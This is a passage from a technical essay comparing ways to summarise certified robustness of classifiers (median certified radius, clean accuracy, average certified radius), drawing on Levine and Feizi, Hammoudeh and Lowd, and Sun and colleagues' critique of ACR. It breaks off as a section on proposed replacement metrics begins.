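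ρ = (σ/4) · ln(p / (1 − p)),

where σ is the noise level. The radius is exactly 0 only if p is exactly one half, so a median of exactly 0 should almost never occur. But the paper reports it for two noise levels on MNIST. The likely explanation is that correct labels with less than half of the votes were entered as 0.

At the higher of these noise levels, the classifier labelled only 49.4% of the digits correctly and abstained on 1.3%, so the median might be expected to be N/A. However, the certification step draws new samples to find the leading label, and it may have found the correct one for enough of the abstained digits to bring the total correct above 50%.

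### 16 pixels or 33

The main objection to ranking errors last is that, on a hard task, the errors can decide the result. Let a be the share of images with a correct label, and suppose it is above one half. The errors fill the bottom of the order, so the median image is not in the middle of the correct ones. Counting from the least robust correct image, it is a fraction

(a − ½) / a

of the way up. On MNIST, where Levine and Feizi's best setting has an accuracy of 96.7%, this is 48%, and the errors hardly matter. On ImageNet they matter a great deal.

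The table gives Levine and Feizi's three ImageNet settings. For 224 × 224 pixel images, the last two columns follow from the formula above and the earlier formula for the share of fragments an attacker can affect.

| Pixels kept (k) | Accuracy | Median, all images | Median, correct images only | Position of the overall median among correct images | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
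| 500 | 52.75% | 0 | 63 | 5% | 69 |
| 1,000 | 61.00% | 16 | 33 | 18% | 34 |
| 2,000 | 62.50% | 11 | 16 | 20% | 17 |

With k = 1,000, the median is 16 pixels over all images and 33 over the correctly classified ones. An image with a radius of 16 pixels is less robust than about four fifths of those the classifier gets right, so 16 is clearly too low to describe a typical correct answer. Levine and Feizi themselves say that the errors skew the median here.

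Some of the errors also have little to do with the defence. Without any smoothing, the same type of network gets about 24% of ImageNet images wrong. The defence with k = 1,000 gets 39% wrong, so well over half of its errors might have occurred anyway. All of them still count against the defence in the overall median.

However, the median over correct images has a worse problem. It ranks k = 500 first, even though that setting fails to return the right label for nearly half of the images. It also measures little other than k. Hiding more pixels raises the largest radius a unanimous vote could certify, and all three medians are close to this limit (63 of 69 pixels, 33 of 34, and 16 of 17). The overall median is the better guide for choosing between these settings.

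There is a good case for reporting both medians, because they measure different things. The median over all images describes the guarantee for the whole system, before anyone knows which labels are right. The median over correct images can show what is holding a defence back. With k = 1,000, the typical correct image is already within one pixel of the limit, so stronger votes for these images would barely help. To raise the overall median at this setting, researchers would have to get more images right or improve the least robust of the correct ones.

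A reader can find both medians from a certified accuracy curve. The median over correct images is the largest threshold at which the curve is at least half the clean accuracy (30.5% for k = 1,000), apart from small differences that abstention can cause. But one median and the accuracy aren't enough to work out the other median. When comparing two defences, it also helps to take each one's median over the images that both label correctly, since otherwise each defence is judged on its own set of correctly labelled images.

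Some recent work reports radii over more than one group of inputs. *RRISE* (2026), which trains a model to estimate certified radii, gives one distribution for the certified inputs alone and another for borderline inputs, whose leading label has between 50% and 75% of the votes. It reports the second as a share of the whole test set, so the curve is higher when more inputs are borderline. One method had a high curve because two thirds of the test set was borderline. The paper treats this as a warning sign, though a high curve can look like a success.

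### What the middle value leaves out

A classifier with an accuracy below 50% has no median certified robustness, however robust its correct answers are. The CIFAR-10 ensemble of 1,024 members was the best of the five compared earlier against changes to 91 pixels, but its median is N/A, the same as that of a classifier that guesses at random.

When a defence's accuracy is close to 50%, a few more errors can leave it without a median. With k = 500, Levine and Feizi's defence correctly classified 211 of the 400 ImageNet images in their test, and its median was 0. Twelve more errors would have changed the median to N/A, and another random sample of 400 images could easily have produced that many.

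When the threat model counts pixels or features, the median also changes in whole steps. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, a median of 8 pixels requires 5,000 images with a radius of at least 8, and with 4,999 the median is 7 or lower. Five of the settings that Levine and Feizi tried on MNIST have a median of 7, and the medians don't show which of them came closest to 8.

Small differences between designs are hard to interpret for the same reason. When Levine and Feizi marked hidden pixels with the average shade of the training images instead of a special "no information" value, the median fell from 8 to 7 on MNIST and stayed at 7 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on each dataset, so the change may have done equal harm on both.

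Ratios between small medians need particular care. Hammoudeh and Lowd report a median of 4 features on their weather data, against 1 for the improved pixel-hiding defence, and describe their guarantees on tabular data as three to four times larger. If the lower median rose by one step, to 2, the ratio would halve. The original pixel-hiding defence has a median of 0 on this dataset, so a ratio to it is undefined. If authors also reported certified accuracy at the median and at the next step up, readers could see how close each median was to changing.

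Continuous radii avoid the steps, but any median ignores how far the other values are from it. For example, on the same eleven inputs, defence A might get five wrong and certify the other six at radius 10, while defence B gets all eleven right and certifies each at radius 9.

| | Certified accuracy at 0 | at 9 | at 10 | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 55% | 55% | 55% | 10 |
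| Defence B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 9 |

Sorted, A's eleven entries are five errors followed by six tens, so the median is the sixth entry, 10. A therefore has the higher median, although it fails on five inputs that B gets right. The two certified accuracy curves cross between 9 and 10, and A is better only against attacks in that range. Against smaller attacks, B guarantees almost twice as many correct answers. Few people would choose A unless they expected attacks of a size between 9 and 10.

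The median can also hide differences in accuracy when robustness is tested with attacks. In the study by Saralajew and colleagues, an ordinary neural network labelled 99% of clean MNIST digits correctly and the simplest version of the classifier based on stored examples labelled 83%, but both had a median attack size of 1.5 in L2 distance.

The example also shows that the median resists outliers only while they make up less than half of the list. Defence A has already reached this limit, so one more error would change its median from 10 to N/A. Defence B could get five inputs wrong and still have a median of 9.

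The definition and proof also work for shares other than 50%, so researchers could report the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is at least 90%. By this measure, B scores 9 and A has no score. This figure is more useful than the median for a system that has to be right nearly every time. On a task like ImageNet, where accuracy under these defences is barely above 50%, a share of 25% would at least give every setting a score. The usual alternative is to average the radii, counting errors as zero, which also puts B first, by 9 to about 5.5.

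## Why clean accuracy is reported beside the median

In Levine and Feizi's MNIST results, the classifier with a median of 8 pixels labels 97% of unattacked digits correctly. A classifier that got only 51% right could have the same median. Hammoudeh and Lowd follow Levine and Feizi in reporting clean accuracy beside the median because certified defences generally trade one for the other, so a researcher who reports only one can raise it at the expense of the other.

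### Hiding more of the image

Certified defences limit an attacker's influence by restricting the information that reaches the classifier. They may hide pixels, add noise or divide the training data, and in each case one setting controls how much information the defence withholds.

The first three columns below are from Levine and Feizi's MNIST results. The last two are calculated from the earlier formula for the share of fragments an attacker can affect.

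| Pixels kept (k) | Accuracy | Median | Largest possible radius | Vote share needed to certify 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.32% | N/A | 101 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 74.90% | 0 | 52 | 55.0% |
| 20 | 90.29% | 3 | 26 | 59.8% |
| 30 | 94.68% | 7 | 17 | 64.5% |
| 45 | 96.72% | 8 | 11 | 71.1% |
| 60 | 97.78% | 7 | 8 | 77.3% |
| 100 | 98.75% | 4 | 5 | 92.1% |

The median first rises and then falls because extra pixels have two opposite effects. They make each fragment easier to recognise, so the correct label gets more votes. But they also make each fragment more likely to contain an altered pixel, so the correct label needs more votes for the same certificate.

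With k = 20, a digit needs only 59.8% of the votes to be safe against changes to 4 pixels, but fewer than half of the digits reach that share. With k = 45, more than half reach the 87.8% needed for 8 pixels. Above k = 45, the base classifier already labels most fragments correctly, so keeping more pixels adds few votes but raises the required share. With k = 100, even a unanimous vote certifies a digit against changes to only 5 pixels.

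Accuracy and robustness therefore conflict only in the lower part of the table. Increasing k from 5 pixels to 45 improves both, so by these two measures there is no reason to choose a smaller k. Increasing it from 45 to 100 halves the median but raises accuracy by two percentage points, which cuts the share of digits without a correct answer by more than half, from 3.3% to 1.3%. Someone who expects few attacks might reasonably choose k = 100.

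### Dividing the training data

Levine and Feizi's defence against poisoning trains each member of an ensemble on a separate part of the training set. It gives these results on CIFAR-10, with the median measured in training images inserted or removed.

| Parts | Images per part (average) | Average accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
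| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | N/A | 500 |

As with the ensembles that divide pixels, adding members raises the largest possible radius but makes each one less accurate. With 1,000 parts, each member is trained on about five images of each class and classifies less than a quarter of images correctly. At all three settings, the median is either near its peak or falling as members are added. It must rise at first, because an ensemble with fewer than 18 members can't certify 9 changes even when it is unanimous.

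A defence can have better clean accuracy and a better median than another and still be worse against large attacks. The ensemble with 50 members has the best clean accuracy and the best median, but its certified accuracy falls below that of the ensemble with 250 members as attacks get larger. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) found that 50 members certify 19.36% of the test images against 20 insertions or removals, while 250 members certify 34.01%.

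How much accuracy a defence loses depends on what it withholds from each member of the ensemble. If an attacker can change labels but not images, every member can safely learn visual features from all the images, and only the labels need dividing. Levine and Feizi also tested this version on CIFAR-10. Going from 50 parts to 1,000 raised the median certified robustness from 25 changed labels to 392, while clean accuracy fell only from 90.89% to 89.02%.

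*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) shows the same contrast for classifiers of linked items, such as papers connected by citations. Dividing the labels into 100 parts, with no other change, cut clean accuracy to just over 20%. Adding semi-supervised learning, which also uses the unlabelled items, generally restored it to 70–80%.

The same paper also divides the links among the ensemble's members. With more than about 30 parts, the ensemble was less accurate than an ordinary network that ignores the links. Attacks on the links can't affect that network, so its certified radius against them is infinite.

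### A classifier that ignores its input

A constant classifier ignores the image entirely. It is the limiting case of the pixel-hiding defence. When k = 0, every fragment is blank, so all the votes agree and no change to the image can alter them.

Settings near this limit behave much like a constant classifier. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests of the improved pixel-hiding defence on MNIST, keeping 3 pixels gave a certified accuracy of 15.91% at an attack size of zero and 11.30% at 40 pixels. That was the best result at 40 pixels among the ten settings they tested for this defence, but it is slightly below the 11.35% that answering "1" for every digit scores at any attack size.

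On CIFAR-10, each class makes up a tenth of the test set, so a constant classifier has a certified accuracy of 10% at every threshold. Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble of 85 members, each using a separate set of pixels, has a certified accuracy of only 7.77% at 39 pixels. A comparison at that threshold alone would favour the constant classifier. The ensemble does better on the other two measures, with a clean accuracy of 66.24% and a median of 10 pixels. The constant classifier has a clean accuracy of 10%, and its median is N/A.

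Ranking errors last no longer rules out a constant classifier when one class is common enough. Suppose a share q of the test inputs belongs to class c, and a classifier always answers c. It is right on exactly those inputs, each with an infinite radius, so

CA(r) = q for every r.

The median of a constant classifier depends on q, the fraction of the test set that belongs to the class it predicts. If q is at least one half, certified accuracy is at least 50% at every attack size and the median is infinite. Otherwise, certified accuracy never reaches 50% and the median is N/A. With two classes, one makes up at least half of the test set, so a classifier that always predicts that class has an infinite median.

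Levine and Feizi tested their defence against changed labels on the two-class task of telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. Their classifier labelled 95.5% of the test images correctly, and all of those answers were safe against changes to 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels. The MNIST test set has 1,135 ones and 1,028 sevens, so a classifier that always answers "1" is right 52.5% of the time. Its median is infinite because it is right on more than half of the images and no label change can alter its answers. Ranking by the median alone would place it above Levine and Feizi's classifier, although its clean accuracy is 43 points lower.

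Clean accuracy does not always reveal a constant classifier. Li argues that a classifier cannot get a high certified accuracy by predicting the majority class unless its predictions are also correct and certified. In network traffic, such predictions may meet both conditions. If 90% of the test traffic were harmless, a classifier that labelled all traffic harmless would have a clean accuracy of 90%, a certified accuracy of 90% at every radius and an infinite median, yet it would miss every intrusion. For such a test set, readers also need the share of the largest class or the accuracy for each class.

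### Comparing two pairs of numbers

One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean accuracy and median certified robustness, and better on at least one. The comparison is then easy, although the certified accuracy curves may still cross at other radii. If neither dominates, researchers can match the defences on one measure and compare them on the other.

Hammoudeh and Lowd did this for their ensembles and the improved pixel-hiding defence. The first two columns of results show each method at its best median. The last column gives the ensemble's accuracy at a setting whose median is at least as high as pixel hiding's best median.

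| Dataset | Ensemble, best median | Pixel hiding, best median | Ensemble, matched median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels, 62.4% | 10 pixels, 64.7% | 75.0% |
| MNIST | 12 pixels, 87.2% | 10 pixels, 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Weather | 4 features, 76.1% | 1 feature, 75.2% | 85.3% |
| House prices | 3 features, 65.5% | 1 feature, 67.2% | 84.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's headline median is 13 pixels, against 10 for pixel hiding. Its clean accuracy is 2.3 points lower at these settings, so neither method is better on both measures. An ensemble of 40 members matches pixel hiding's median of 10 with accuracy more than ten points higher, which settles the comparison in the ensemble's favour.

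Comparing the defences at matched accuracy gives the same answer. An ensemble of 85 members using the two-round voting rule has an accuracy of 66.61% and a median of 12, so it dominates pixel hiding's best setting. Comparing only the best medians would not show this.

Of the 19 pixel-hiding settings that Hammoudeh and Lowd list for CIFAR-10, 17 are dominated by at least one ensemble. The two exceptions have accuracies of 86.54% and 82.49%, with medians of 3 and 5. For each exception, an ensemble that is at most about one percentage point less accurate has a higher median. The ensembles' advantage therefore doesn't depend on choosing a favourable setting, and their guarantee also covers tampering with training data.

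A matched comparison can still leave out other drawbacks. Wang and colleagues started with an ensemble that divides the training images among its members, and improved it by letting each image help train several members instead of one. A poisoned image can then affect several votes, but the ensemble also has more votes, so the share at risk stays the same. The proof gives a stronger guarantee because some of the affected members may already vote for the wrong label, and the attacker gains nothing by changing those votes.

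On CIFAR-10 with the equivalent of 50 parts, clean accuracy barely changed, from 70.15% to 70.44%. Certified accuracy against 10 insertions or removals rose from 46.44% to 50.31%, which lifted the median from 9 to at least 10. This is a clear improvement when clean accuracy and the median are considered together, but it required 1,600 classifiers instead of 50.

Sometimes neither defence dominates and no matched settings are available. Adding the two numbers makes no sense, because one is a percentage and the other may be a number of pixels. The choice then depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker alters up to r pixels in a share π of the inputs and leaves the rest alone, a defence guarantees an accuracy of about

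(1 − π) × clean accuracy + π × certified accuracy at r.

Of the two CIFAR-10 settings with the best medians, the ensemble has a clean accuracy of 62.35% and a certified accuracy of 50.04% against attacks of 13 pixels, while pixel hiding has 64.74% and 46.17%. Pixel hiding therefore guarantees more correct answers than the ensemble only if π, the share of inputs attacked, is below about 38%. Calculating this threshold requires the certified accuracy at the chosen attack size, which clean accuracy and the median don't provide.

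### The accuracy of an undefended model

Comparing two defences doesn't show how much accuracy either loses relative to an undefended model. Hammoudeh and Lowd write that their gains in median robustness come with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this is true relative to pixel hiding. But a single undefended network of the same type labels 95.40% of the images correctly. The ensemble with a median of 13 is 33 percentage points less accurate than that network and makes about eight times as many mistakes on ordinary images. The ensemble with a median of 10 is 20 points less accurate.

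The undefended accuracy also helps to separate the effect of a defence from that of the model inside it. For the weather data, Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensembles use decision trees, while pixel hiding can't use trees and relies on a linear model. Without any defence, trees predict 92.7% of the temperatures to within 3°C and a linear model predicts 86.1%, so some of the ten-point gap in the matched comparison might come from the trees. To test this, Hammoudeh and Lowd built ensembles of linear models. One had an accuracy of 83.3% and a median of 2, against 75.2% and 1 for pixel hiding, so most of the advantage remains.

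On harder tasks, a low score may reflect the task more than the defence. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) divided the training data for ImageNet, at 64 × 64 pixels, among the members of an ensemble. An ensemble with three members labelled 35.92% of the test images correctly, and an ensemble with 16 members labelled 18.29% correctly. Both medians are N/A because both accuracies are below 50%. A single undefended model reached only 52.53%, so any defence that lowered accuracy by more than 2.53 percentage points would have had no median.

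With three votes, the defence lowers accuracy by nearly 17 points and can certify an image against at most one insertion or removal. If Wang and Feizi had omitted the undefended result, readers could not tell how much of the 64% error rate came from the defence.

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a theorem about this trade-off, in which each input has many features that are only weakly related to the correct label. Together the features predict the label very well, because averaging cancels out their errors. But if an attacker can shift every feature slightly, the small shifts add up and can reverse the prediction. A robust classifier has to ignore these features, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

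The theorem applies to some data distributions, so it doesn't establish that the 33-point loss on CIFAR-10 was necessary. The gap between the ensemble and pixel hiding at the same median suggests that much of the loss depends on the method.

### The pair in recent papers

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have tried to weaken the trade-off. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) defends text classifiers by classifying many copies of a text, each with random words deleted, and taking a vote. Earlier versions of this defence deleted the same proportion of every text, although long texts can usually lose more words and remain recognisable. AdaptDel adjusts the proportion to the text's length, so it doesn't need one compromise for all texts.

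Huang and colleagues report little or no loss of clean accuracy, while the median size of the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This size is the number of different texts the certificate covers, which grows extremely fast with the number of edits. Replacing five words in a 200-word text, with a vocabulary of 50,000, can produce about 10³³ texts. An increase of 30 orders of magnitude may therefore mean only about five more edited words.

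A better proof can also change which setting is best. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) study the ensembles that divide training labels. The usual proof assumes that one changed label can reverse a member's vote, whereas their method calculates how many changes each member can withstand.

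Suppose all ten members of an ensemble vote "cat", ties go to "cat", and reversing any member's vote takes 30 changed labels. An attacker has to reverse six votes, so the new proof certifies 179 changes, while the usual one certifies only 5. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median number of label changes up to 26.5% higher with 10 parts than with 1,000. Using many parts was therefore partly a response to a weak proof. The 26.5% figure compares medians, so readers still need the clean accuracy of both ensembles to judge whether one dominates.

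Other recent papers report clean accuracy beside certified accuracy at fixed attack sizes. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) studies networks trained to be easy to verify at one chosen attack size. The verifier checks only whether each answer is safe at that size, so there are no radii from which to take a median. The paper also reports accuracy under a strong standard attack, which is an upper bound on certified accuracy.

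*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports close to full dominance on CIFAR-10. Its method has higher clean accuracy than the earlier defences it lists, and higher certified accuracy at L2 distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. These four points on the curve are stronger evidence of dominance than clean accuracy and a median, because they leave less room for the curves to cross. On ImageNet, the paper describes its certified accuracy only as competitive with the best earlier methods, and the method's main advantage is speed.

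## The average certified radius and the case against it

The median ignores how far the other radii lie from it, and clean accuracy adds only the starting point of the certified accuracy curve. A mean uses every radius. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean over the whole test set, with each wrong answer counting as zero:

ACR = (1/n) · Σ Rᵢ · 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ].

In the earlier example of ten digits, the eight correct answers have radii of 0, 2, 4, 5, 8, 8, 9 and 11 pixels. These add up to 47, and dividing by all ten digits gives an ACR of 4.7 pixels. The two misread digits count as zero, although one of them has a radius of 10.

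### One number for the whole curve

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the average certified radius (ACR) because two certified accuracy curves are hard to rank unless one is higher at every radius. ACR always produces a ranking because it reduces each curve to a single number, the area under it. In a test set of n inputs, each correctly classified input with certified radius R raises the curve by 1/n from 0 to R, adding R/n to the area. The ACR is the sum of these contributions.

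The area gives equal weight to every attack size. One extra percentage point of certified accuracy between radii 2.0 and 2.25 adds as much to the area as one between 0 and 0.25. This weighting would be right if attacks of every size up to the largest certified radius were equally likely.

MACER is a training method that teaches a network to label noisy images correctly and to enlarge the certified radius, up to a cap, for images it already gets right. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, it reached an ACR of 0.556, against 0.538 for SmoothAdv, an earlier method that trains on noisy images altered by attacks. MACER had higher certified accuracy at radii of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, but SmoothAdv had higher certified accuracy at 0.75, with 47% against MACER's 43%.

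ACR is appealing partly because it seems to reward accuracy as well as robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) points out that more noise enlarges some radii but also causes more errors, each counted as a radius of zero, so adding noise does not always raise the ACR. Measurements by Mohapatra and colleagues on CIFAR-10 confirm this.

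| Noise level σ | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Mean radius, correct images only | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Accuracy in the worst class | 67.8% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 20.8% | 5.4% | 1.2% |

The mean radius over correctly classified images keeps rising with σ, so anyone who ranked by it would add noise without limit. ACR peaks and then falls, but it penalises errors only weakly. ACR is the share of images classified correctly multiplied by their mean radius, so the first two rows imply that the classifier gets roughly 80% of images right at σ = 0.12 and about 18% at σ = 3.00, yet ACR is higher at σ = 3.00. Between σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, ACR barely changes, while accuracy in the worst class halves.

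Nandi and colleagues also avoid relying on ACR alone. They tune each method to the same clean accuracy before comparing ACRs, because a larger ACR at a lower clean accuracy may not be an improvement.

### A constant classifier with a large average

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using ACR to evaluate randomized smoothing. They first prove that a constant classifier can reach any ACR if the sampling budget N (the number of noisy copies per input) is large enough.

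The proof is short. With K classes, the most common one covers at least 1/K of the test inputs, and a classifier that always predicts it is right on all of those. Every noisy copy gets the same label. If the true probability of that label were p, then N votes out of N would occur with probability pᴺ. With an allowed error rate of α, the votes therefore prove only that p is at least α^(1/N), and

ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

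As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit.

However, a constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with the number of noisy copies. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, α = 0.001 and the usual 100,000 copies of each image, it is 0.38. The best trained model that Sun and colleagues report at this noise level has an ACR of 0.844, and the constant classifier would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies of each image to match it. Raising σ inflates the score much more easily, because noise can't change a constant answer and the radius is proportional to σ. At σ = 3, with 100,000 copies, the constant classifier would score 1.14, more than three times what Mohapatra and colleagues measured for a trained network. Comparing ACRs across noise levels is therefore risky even when the number of copies is fixed.

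In a smaller example from Sun and colleagues, the budget changes the ranking of two classifiers. The test set has two classes of equal size, σ is 1 and α is 0.001. One classifier always predicts the same class, so it is right on half of the inputs. The other is right on every input and gives the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies. The columns for the proven vote share are derived from the published ACRs.

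| Noisy copies (N) | Constant: proven vote share | Constant: ACR | 90% classifier: proven vote share | 90% classifier: ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.1% | 0.565 | 70.7% | 0.544 |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.750 | 77.5% | 0.756 |
| 200 | 96.6% | 0.913 | 81.8% | 0.909 |

The constant classifier has the higher ACR at 50 copies, falls behind at 100, and leads again from 200 onwards. It stays ahead because the other classifier's certified vote share can't exceed 90%, which limits its ACR to 1.28. At 100,000 copies, the ACR is about 1.9 for the constant classifier and 1.26 for the other. Almost any user would prefer the other classifier, which is right on every input, so more careful measurement makes the ranking worse.

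The example depends on having only two classes, which lets the constant classifier get half of the inputs right. But trained models also differ in how many inputs they get right and in how large their vote shares are, so changing the budget can change their ranking.

### The steep end of the radius formula

The second argument applies at a fixed budget. The radius formula for Gaussian noise, σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), gets steeper as the top label's probability, p_A, approaches 1. Its slope is about 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 6σ at 0.9, 38σ at 0.99 and 300σ at 0.999. Above about 0.9999, a small increase in p_A adds more than a thousand times as much radius as the same increase near 0.5.

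With σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0 to 0.76 adds the same 0.7. (With exact probabilities instead of confidence bounds, the 0.76 would be 0.78.) Both changes raise ACR equally, even though the first corrects only 9 noisy copies in every 1,000 of an image that was already safe against large attacks, while the second makes the classifier correct, with a useful margin, on an image it never got right.

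The radius does grow by 0.7 in both cases, and equal credit would be fair if attacks between 2.3 and 3.0 were as likely as attacks below 0.7. So the argument is against ACR's equal weighting of attack sizes, and its strength depends on which attacks a user expects. It is strong for systems that have to work for everyone. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model that has a high ACR but never learns certain difficult faces.

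Under the usual procedure, a correct label with less than half of the votes adds nothing to the ACR, so training that improves such an image raises the ACR only if the label's share passes one half. Delattre and colleagues note that the version of the formula that uses the runner-up's probability can certify some of these images. For example, with 45% of the votes for "cat" and 30% for "dog", the radius is about 0.2σ, so hard images like this one would add a little to the ACR.

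### Hard inputs in training

These arguments matter because researchers use ACR as more than a supplement. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them adapted a model and claimed the best results to date. Eight of the ten reported ACR, and seven of those did not have higher certified accuracy at every radius, so their claims rested on ACR.

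Researchers have also used ACR to choose which models represent earlier work. Zhai and colleagues had hundreds of published SmoothAdv models to choose from and took the one with the highest ACR at each noise level. The model they chose at σ = 0.5 had an ACR of 0.709 but labelled only 50% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The SmoothAdv model that Sun and colleagues tested at the same noise level had a lower ACR, 0.684, but labelled 65% correctly.

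Sun and colleagues compared the newer training methods with Gaussian training, which only adds noise to the training images. On CIFAR-10, more images had p_A close to 1 under the newer methods, but more also had p_A close to 0. Gaussian training had the highest certified accuracy at radius 0 at all three noise levels tested, and the newer methods overtook it only at larger radii.

The researchers also measured the size of each image's gradient during training, which indicates how strongly the image affects the network's weights. With Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, easy images (p_A above one half) had gradients 0.45 times as large as those of hard images. With CAT-RS, the published method with the best ACR, the ratio was 4.28. The ratios for the other three methods measured were between 0.78 and 1.00 and did not follow the order of their ACRs, so this is only rough evidence that giving easy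 images more weight in training explains the gains in ACR.

A more direct test was to neglect hard images on purpose. Sun and colleagues changed Gaussian training in three ways:

- Partway through training, they discarded every image whose p_A was below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the noise level. This left 91% of the training set at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0.
- They showed the network the remaining images more often if their approximate certified radius was larger.
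- They replaced random noise with noise of the same length that the network found harder, so that easy images still had something to teach it.

The resulting models had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, with 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 against 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. Only the lead at σ = 1.0 is clear. The other two are tiny, and over three repeated runs at σ = 0.25 the recipe averaged 0.561, slightly below CAT-RS. On ImageNet, it recovered between 85% and 97% of the best method's gain over Gaussian training. The recipe ignores hard images, so the fact that it matched years of work is still strong evidence that a method can achieve a high ACR without handling them.

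Discarding images does surprisingly little damage, however. When Sun and colleagues made only that change at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy rose at every radius they report, including from 65.7% to 68.4% at radius 0, and ACR rose from 0.525 to 0.627. (The Gaussian model in this comparison was slightly weaker than the one in their main results.) Using only the harder noise raised ACR further, to 0.701, but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0 to 63.4%. The pattern was similar at σ = 0.25. Discarding images reduced accuracy substantially only at σ = 1.0, where the recipe removes 42% of them. At lower noise, most of the harm to hard images seems to come from training so intensively on the easy ones.

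### When the mean and the median disagree

The CIFAR-10 results of Sun and colleagues also show how far ACR and the median can diverge. They give certified accuracy at radii in steps of 0.25, so each median is known only to within a range.

| Training, noise level | Certified accuracy at 0 | at 0.25 | at 0.50 | at 0.75 | Median | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 32.4% | about 0.50 | 0.486 |
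| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.562 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.0 | 51.5% | 44.1% | 36.5% | 29.4% | 0 to 0.25 | 0.534 |
| CAT-RS, σ = 0.5 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 44.6% | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.757 |
| Recipe, σ = 0.25 | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 48.3% | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.564 |
| Recipe, σ = 0.5 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 44.4% | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.760 |
| Recipe, σ = 1.0 | 42.0% | 39.4% | 36.5% | 33.9% | N/A | 0.844 |

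Among the three Gaussian models, the one with σ = 0.25 ranks first by median certified robustness and last by ACR. With so little noise, no image can have a certified radius of 1.0, while the model with σ = 0.5 certifies 23.7% of images at that radius. These large radii raise the mean but not the median, because fewer than half of the images have them.

At σ = 1.0, the other six methods all beat Gaussian training on ACR, with scores from 0.757 to 0.844, the highest in the whole comparison. Yet each of the six gets most images wrong, with certified accuracy at radius 0 between 39.5% and 45.7%, so none of them has a median. Gaussian training is the only method with a median, although its ACR is the worst of the seven.

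The two measures can also disagree at the same noise level. At σ = 0.5 the recipe has the best ACR, but CAT-RS has a higher median because it certifies 50.5% of images at radius 0.50, while the recipe certifies 49.6%. Both gaps are small.

Some criticisms of ACR do not apply to the median. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an image that is already above the median leaves the median unchanged. The budget N also matters less. At a fixed σ, a larger p_A always means a larger radius, so the same image stays in the middle of the order whatever the budget. Apart from sampling error, two methods with the same σ therefore keep their order by median as N changes, unless N is too small to certify the middle image at all. Their order by mean can change, because changing N affects some radii more than others.

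Ranking classifiers by median radius can give the same order at every budget and still be misleading. In the two-class example, the constant classifier is right on exactly half of the inputs, so its median radius equals its full radius (1.13 at 50 copies, against a median of 0.544 for the other classifier), and it ranks first at every budget. The median is safer on CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, because a constant classifier is right on only a tenth of the inputs and so has no median radius.

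The criticism about hard inputs applies even more strongly to the median. A method can give up on every input whose radius is below the median without lowering the median, whereas giving up on any correctly classified input with a positive radius lowers ACR. The recipe also scores well on the median. By interpolation, its median at σ = 0.25 is about 0.71, level with CAT-RS, and no other model in the comparison has a higher one.

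### Proposed replacements

For a fixed budget and confidence level, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, with the noise level chosen separately for each radius. The resulting curve is an envelope like those Hammoudeh and Lowd plotted, so its points may come from different models.

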